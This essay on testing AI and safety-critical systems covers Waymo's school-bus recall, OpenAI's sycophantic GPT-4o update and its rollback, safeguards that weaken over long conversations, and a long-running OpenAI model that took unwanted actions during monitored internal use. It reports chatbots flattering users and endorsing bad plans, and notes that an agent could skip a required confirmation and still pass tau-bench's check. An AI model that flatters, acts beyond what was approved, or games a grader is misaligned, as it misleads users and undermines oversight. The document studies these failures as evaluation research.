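The Tempe crossing is hard to place in this table because the people who trained Uber's drivers knew that jaywalkers were a hazard, but the software's design did not account for them. One department can know that an expected use is hazardous while another has never analysed it. A company could move many such scenarios out of the unknown area by asking its test drivers what they see every day.

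### Why 275 million miles

A catalogue of scenarios can't show how much harm the missing ones will cause. Driving on real roads can, because it samples scenarios at their true frequencies, but serious harm is so rare that cars would have to drive enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, they took human drivers' rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how many failure-free miles would show, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car was no worse.

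The zero-failure bound gives the answer if each mile counts as one test and each death as a failure. The bound is p ≈ 3/n, so the number of miles is

n ≈ 3/p = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Paddock told GlobalSpec at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Even if no one had died over that distance, the true death rate could still have been some 200 times that of human drivers.

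A death during the test raises the distance needed. The calculation then looks for the rate at which so few deaths would be a 5% fluke:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

These distances would show only that the car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, not that the car is safer than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until many self-driving cars are already on the roads.

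The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If a developer changes the software after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

### What the crash data show by 2026

Waymo lists about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is 200 times what any developer had logged in 2016, but still just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Waymo also changed its software over those miles. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a comparison of deaths to show much.

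Less severe crashes happen more often and so provide evidence sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer. These figures imply about 58 crashes for the human benchmark and about three for Waymo. A count that small depends heavily on chance, so Waymo's underlying average could plausibly be nearly eight, which would still be about 87% below the benchmark. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo reports a reduction of 82%, or 357 fewer crashes.

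Other comparisons with human drivers also favor driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. A later study of 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims are a useful check because they come from people seeking compensation, not from the company's own crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and 90% lower than for human drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

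This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where the cars operate. It is weaker evidence about other places, because the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). It also excludes dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a crash.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in the rest of the United States, must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. Developers have long known about this situation. The NTSB's account of Uber's test cars in 2018 gives a stopped school bus as an example of an event employees could record on the car's tablet.

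In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin complained of repeated violations. The district wrote in a letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), that one car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

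Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

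Waymo had designed its software to deal with school buses, whereas Uber had not designed its software to deal with jaywalkers. But Waymo apparently had not worked out how the new predictions would affect an older rule about making way. This was another interaction failure, and the millions of miles driven before the August release could not have revealed it. A developer can guard against such failures by rerunning the whole scenario catalogue after each release, provided that the entry for school buses includes situations in which the software classifies the car as being in the way.

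In the first known case, a Waymo car passed a school bus on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over making way. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said the recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

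According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the violations continued after Waymo tested its software on the Austin district's own buses in December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January. The NTSB describes this last incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly, then sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

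As at Yakima, fixing one fault left another way for the same danger to occur. This time the software had a safeguard for cases of doubt, but it depended on a person, who gave the wrong answer. The software would have passed a simulation that always supplied the correct answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. To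 allow a failure rate to be calculated for those months, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped school buses its cars met and how many they passed.

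## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: flattery that the tests did not measure

A chatbot's failures can be hard to notice, especially when they please the user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or bad for them. OpenAI had tried the update on real users before releasing it, and they had liked it.

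### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

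Users had started complaining at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user asked, as a joke, whether a cafe serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes a reply that called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". The user said that ChatGPT had also advised him to invest $30,000 in it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

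### Four checks

OpenAI put each new version of GPT-4o through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI tested | Why the flattery got through |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of messages, covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who chatted with it | Some felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
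| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could do harm with the model, plus its answers on topics such as suicide and health | The flattered users were asking ordinary questions in good faith |
| Small A/B tests | How a small number of real users responded to the new version | The tests recorded whether users liked the replies |

OpenAI already required its models not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, had an entire section on the subject. Methods of testing for sycophancy also existed. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on its own, but it was not ready for the April release.

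Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, where some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article. According to some of them, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI staff had identified the sycophancy before the release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the good A/B results.

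OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", and Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. To judge how much weight testers' doubts deserve in general, OpenAI would need to look beyond this one launch and find out how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

### Real users and the wrong measure

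In an A/B test, a company gives one group of users the current version of a product and another group the new one, then compares the results. The inputs are as realistic as possible, because real users make their own requests and each kind of request appears as often as it does in ordinary use. Testers of the Therac-25 and of Uber's cars did not have inputs this realistic.

But a tester also needs an oracle, a way to tell good output from bad. For this, OpenAI used its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and their patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a version called HH internally won because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

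Flattery improves these measures. Cheng (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

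A calculation with invented numbers shows what an A/B test makes of this. Suppose a tenth of all ratings concern replies about a bad plan. Users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the replies that praise the plan and 50% of those that criticise it. The new version praises bad plans three times as often as the old one:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans that receive praise | 20% | 60% |
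| Thumbs-up for replies about bad plans | 54% | 62% |
| Thumbs-up for all other replies | 60% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up overall | 59.4% | 60.2% |

The new version wins by 0.8 percentage points. With 50,000 ratings for each version, that difference would usually be statistically significant, and more ratings would only make the company surer of the wrong conclusion. An oracle that counts failures as successes is worse than one that overlooks half of them, because no number of tests can make up for it, even if the inputs are representative.

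The users who made fun of the update had a better oracle, because they asked about obviously bad ideas and knew that any praise was wrong. Someone with a sincere plan can't tell from one warm reply whether the model praises everyone. OpenAI could have used the mocking users' method before the release, by sending the model pairs of good and bad plans and checking whether it praised both. It could also have kept the A/B test and asked someone other than the user to judge a random sample of the replies.

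### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and used fresher training data.

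OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Another invented example shows how that could happen. The main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while signals based on what users like give them 5 and 9. Each of two changes moves a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to the others:

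| Changes made | Weight of the main signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| Either one alone | 75% | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| Both | 50% | 6.50 | 7.00 |

Training still favours the honest reply with either change alone, but favours flattery when both are made. This resembles the interaction failures in NIST's reports, although OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch. Testing more combinations would not have helped, because the tests could not detect the failure.

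According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler explanation, OpenAI's teams found that they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After learning from example replies, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

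These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, because they concern where sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one update had more of it than the last. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the results suggest that removing a bad reward signal would leave much of the sycophancy in place, and much of it seems to have remained after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

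### A use that had grown

OpenAI also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

A shift like this can raise the failure rate of a model, or of ordinary software, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of personal conversations and 0.1% of all others. If personal conversations grow from 1% to 6% of use, the overall rate of flattery rises from 0.20% to 0.69%. Testers who rely on an operational profile therefore need to keep it up to date.

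The 6% is realistic for one chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations with Claude, each from a different user, and found that in roughly 6% of them the user asked what to do about something in their own life. The same share of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 30 million people.

OpenAI had some warning. In 2020, emotionally vulnerable people were already using its technology through Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied emotional attachment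 to ChatGPT, in part by following 981 people who used it daily for a month.

Both accounts can be true, since a company can know about a use for years and still be surprised by how fast it grows. OpenAI expected people to ask for personal advice, and some employees had begun to study the effects, but OpenAI says its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. Uber similarly trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, while its software made no allowance for them.

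After release, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't account for all of these cases, because the conversations took place over months and involved several versions of the model.

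In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give spot checks more weight, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch, a form of staged release.

### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

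OpenAI kept its promise to test its next major model for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report, gives scores from an offline test on messages that resemble real use and could elicit flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both scores, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to flatter in ways that grader overlooks.

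Early A/B tests are more informative. In a random sample of replies to real users, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. The A/B tests that misled the company in April did not measure sycophancy.

Anthropic's analysis shows why such a test should also measure each topic separately. An automatic grader judged 9% of the personal-guidance conversations sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The share was 18% when users pushed back against an answer and 9% when they didn't. Sycophantic guidance makes up only about 0.5% of all conversations, so a tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 58% chance of finding none.

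Anthropic used these findings to train its next models on invented relationship problems. It then gave the new models parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. When discussing relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

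A good score on one sycophancy test may not predict the score on another. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the finished version of SmolLM3 scored 43% on a test of whether it abandons correct answers under pressure, 92% on agreement with users' opinions and 75% on flattery in advice. Forms of sycophancy can also change in opposite directions over time. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models. The tendency to drop a correct answer when challenged had largely disappeared, but the tendency to adjust praise to the user's preference had grown stronger, which a developer testing only for the first would have missed.

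Reducing flattery can also make a model too harsh. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, but that "wet blanket" replies (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones) were slightly more common. A model that discouraged every user would still get a perfect score on a test that counts only flattery.

OpenAI has also added tests for personal conversations. In October 2025 it introduced an evaluation set on emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on the August 2026 update of ChatGPT, has no separate entry for sycophancy in its contents list, but it does include simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

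In OpenAI's deliberately difficult self-harm simulations, the share of replies that broke the company's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. As in April 2025, it gave more weight to good results from real users than to a warning sign in another test. Its evidence was much better this time, because it had measured harmful replies rather than users' approval, but conversations about self-harm are rare enough that a small experiment could miss even a threefold rise.

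## Conversations and tasks longer than the tests

Conversations about self-harm are rare, and some of them are also very long. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The same day, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company for wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

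OpenAI had expected long conversations, since ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. But the company wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which suggests that it found the weakness through use rather than testing.

### Why length defeats coverage

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. Suppose a tester sorts everything a user might write into ten kinds of message, such as asking a question, correcting a detail or mentioning a bad day. A conversation of n turns then has 10ⁿ possible sequences of user messages:

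| Turns | Possible sequences | Time to test them all at a hundred conversations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | a tenth of a second |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 3 years |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁰ years |

A covering array makes it manageable to test for failures that depend on just two messages. Ten turns with ten kinds of message contain 4,500 possible pairs, and going by NIST's figures, fewer than 200 conversations could cover them. But some failures build up gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an audit of nine chatbots with simulated users, found that risks to mental health typically accumulated over several turns.

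The tester also controls only the user's messages. Each of the model's replies becomes part of the input for the next one, so the same user messages can lead to different conversations if the model words one reply differently. On the Therac-25, the order and timing of the operator's keystrokes mattered, but a tester could choose both.

Longer conversations also give each user more chances to meet a failure. If 0.1% of replies break a rule, independently of each other, the chance that a 100-turn conversation contains at least one is

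1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A tester who saw no failures in 3,000 opening replies could not rule out that rate. If the rate rises as the conversation goes on, as OpenAI described, tests of opening replies give no upper bound on the rate in later replies.

Most tests are short. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that multi-turn safety tests commonly use three to ten turns. It also found that a safe first reply does not reliably predict what happens much later in the conversation.

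In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with ChatGPT for replies that could encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering the user or offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company. They collected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply did not have this problem but a later one did. A test using only the opening messages would have missed all of these failures. Newer models gave such replies more often in these conversations than in response to a separate set of opening messages, but the differences between models were similar in both sets. A short test may be good enough for choosing between two models but underestimate how often the chosen one will fail.

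Medical questions show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second. The follow-up questions may be harder, though. To measure the effect of the conversation itself, a tester has to give a model the same task in a single message and over several turns.

### One request spread over several messages

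Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks of six kinds into series of messages. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. The first of the task's five messages asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others mention his sister, his hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that responds before the melting is mentioned will probably answer 3 hours, and must then correct itself.

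Each model received every task in three forms: as the original request, as a list of the same pieces in one message, and spread over several turns. In the last form, a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the user, chose which piece to reveal next and gave away at most one per turn. The list served as a control, to check that splitting the request had not lost any information. With 15 models and ten runs of each task, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4o's average scores, out of 100, were:

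| Task | Original request | List in one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Querying a database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Issuing commands to other software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Describing a table | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| School mathematics | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Summarising documents | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by 39% on average when the request came in pieces. When the pieces came together in a list, models kept 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues explain that a model could attempt an answer at every turn and received credit for its best one, so the scoring even favoured the split conversations.

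Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each task to divide the loss into lost ability and lost reliability. They call a model's 90th-percentile score its *aptitude*, roughly its score in a good run. Its *unreliability* is the gap between that and its 10th-percentile score, which represents a bad run. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4o's score fell from 80 to 66 points in a good run and from 59 to 18 in a bad one.

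The word "aptitude" makes the loss sound milder than it is. In four of the six kinds of task, answers are only right or wrong, so if a model goes from solving a problem in all ten runs to solving it in five, its aptitude stays at 100 even though it now fails half the time. Its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Separating aptitude from unreliability does show that a model can often still solve the task in some runs, so a single test could easily miss the problem.

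The loss appeared with as few as two messages. For 31 tasks, the researchers split the request into between one and eight messages. GPT-4o's score in a bad run fell from 81 with one message to 38 with two and 19 with eight. The experiment is therefore good evidence about requests that users explain bit by bit, but much weaker evidence about safeguards after hundreds of messages, which it did not test.

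Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own mistaken answers. Simple remedies helped little. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn recovered 15% to 20% of the loss, and telling the model to expect an incomplete request raised scores by about 1%. Removing randomness from the models' replies made them much more consistent when they had the whole request at once, but when the request was split across turns, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message.

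The simulated users were unusually cooperative. They kept supplying new facts, never changed their minds and always gave the model everything it needed by the end. Laban and colleagues therefore expect real conversations to go worse. Some could go better, though, because a real user who reads "3 hours" may notice the mistake and point it out.

### Newer models and their own earlier replies

Laban's team later retested the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

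In September 2026 Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published results for five models on 627 such tasks. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost when the request came in pieces:

| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment, but that result is not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' because they scored only the final answer and removed the deliberate randomness, among other differences. Within their study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, which is progress but leaves most of the gap. Grok 4.5 had the best score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

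Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies cause the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores over all tasks rose by an average of only 2.7 points. They rose 22 points for commands to other software but fell 13 points for code, perhaps because a half-finished program is useful to build on.

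Some of these answers would have changed without any edits, since the models did not always give the same answer twice even with the randomness removed. Li and colleagues therefore took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and compared the edited versions with reruns that changed nothing. Editing a single earlier reply still raised the score by 8.5 points on average. Because earlier replies affect what follows, and a model's replies change when a developer updates it, the same script of user messages no longer produces the same test after an update.

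Training can remove much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught small models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. They then trained each model to answer a request split across several messages as it would have answered the same request in one message. On split mathematics problems, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores. They were trained and tested on the same style of split request, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary conversations. But the result suggests that the models already had the ability, and that developers could have recovered much of it once they had found the gap through testing.

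### Risk that emerges over time

OpenAI reported progress on its safeguards within two months of its August 2025 statement. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes sending sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI estimated that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

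In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, so OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take those signs into account. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that another model writes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

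To test the changes, OpenAI wrote difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| In separate conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

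OpenAI reported these improvements without the underlying rates. If the share of safe responses rose by 50%, it was at most 67% before, since a higher starting share would now exceed 100%. That is far below the 95% reported in October, but both figures can be right because the tests differed and OpenAI chose the May cases for their difficulty. A reliability figure for long conversations means little unless the developer also explains how difficult the conversations were.

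In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because ChatGPT could carry a false note about a user into later conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries should help users in danger, but they also give OpenAI more to test, since a reply can now depend on earlier conversations as well as the current one.

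### A long-running model

Length causes similar problems when a model works alone. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model designed to work on difficult tasks for very long periods without supervision. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

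A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted. A series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would have approved, and a check on single actions may miss it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, much as ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long chats.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents. It argues that evaluations should match real use in length as well as content, and reports that models that improved on the new evaluations also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious repeat of the incidents.

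That is a good sign, but a few weeks of limited use may include only a small number of long tasks. If there had been 100, the zero-failure bound would still allow serious failures in up to 3% of long tasks. Evaluations built from past incidents also give little evidence about other failures, as with Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash.

### Staged release and who bears the risk

OpenAI concluded from this episode that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It therefore favours staged release, in which a few monitored users get a system first and the company can pause or withdraw it.

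An example with invented numbers shows why a company might release a new chatbot to a limited group first. Suppose the new version fails seriously in one conversation in 10,000. If the company releases it to everybody and people hold 100 million conversations a day, about 10,000 conversations will fail seriously on the first day. If the company first monitors 30,000 conversations in a limited release, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and only about three users will have experienced one.

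A staged release works only if the people monitoring it recognise the failure. OpenAI had tried the flattering GPT-4o update on a small group in A/B tests and judged the result a success. The first stage must also last long enough for the failure to appear. If a failure appears only after two months of daily conversation, a one-week trial will miss it, however many users take part.

Critics object that users suffer harm while the company learns. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families suing OpenAI, accuses the company of "releasing powerful AI products to the public and learning from what happens". Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to win the AI race. By February 2026 a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 lawsuits over harm to users' mental health,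 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general also sued in October. These are allegations, and OpenAI told Fortune that it was reviewing the Raine complaint.

Defenders of staged release can reply that a company can start with limited access, watch it closely, and reverse it. The July case broadly fits that description, but the release of ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people does not. The Times reported that in 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Even a small first stage might therefore not have revealed the harm. The plaintiffs mainly object to wide release without adequate testing, and someone could agree with them and still support a carefully limited first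 stage.

One weakness of a limited release is that the first users may not resemble later ones. Employees who give a model long technical tasks can discover how it behaves in those tasks, but they are unlikely to confide in it every night for months, as a lonely teenager might. To find failures that arise in such use, a company eventually has to include people who use the model that way. It should tell them they are in a trial and have someone ready to step in.

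Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. Even in OpenAI's monitored internal trial, one unwanted action affected people outside the company before staff could reverse it. That action did little apparent harm, but where a failure could cause irreversible harm, such as a death, even a small first stage needs safeguards that work before anyone notices a problem.

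## Simulated customers compared with 451 real people

Laban and colleagues used a language model to play the user in their snowball problem. Unlike a fixed script, such a user simulator can adapt each message to the previous reply. People can too, but a developer would have to recruit and pay them again for every new version, while a simulator costs cents per conversation. Some developers also train models with simulated users, according to *UserProxyBench* (2026), so a simulator that behaves unlike real people can distort both what a model learns and how it scores.

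### A shop, an airline and a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service software. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. It tests an agent, a language model that can use tools such as commands to look up an order or issue a refund. The agent also receives the shop's or airline's policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

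In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more, but she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The agent should return the bottle, which saves more, and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

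This test oracle is quick and doesn't depend on how anyone words a message. But an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would pass too, although the policy requires confirmation.

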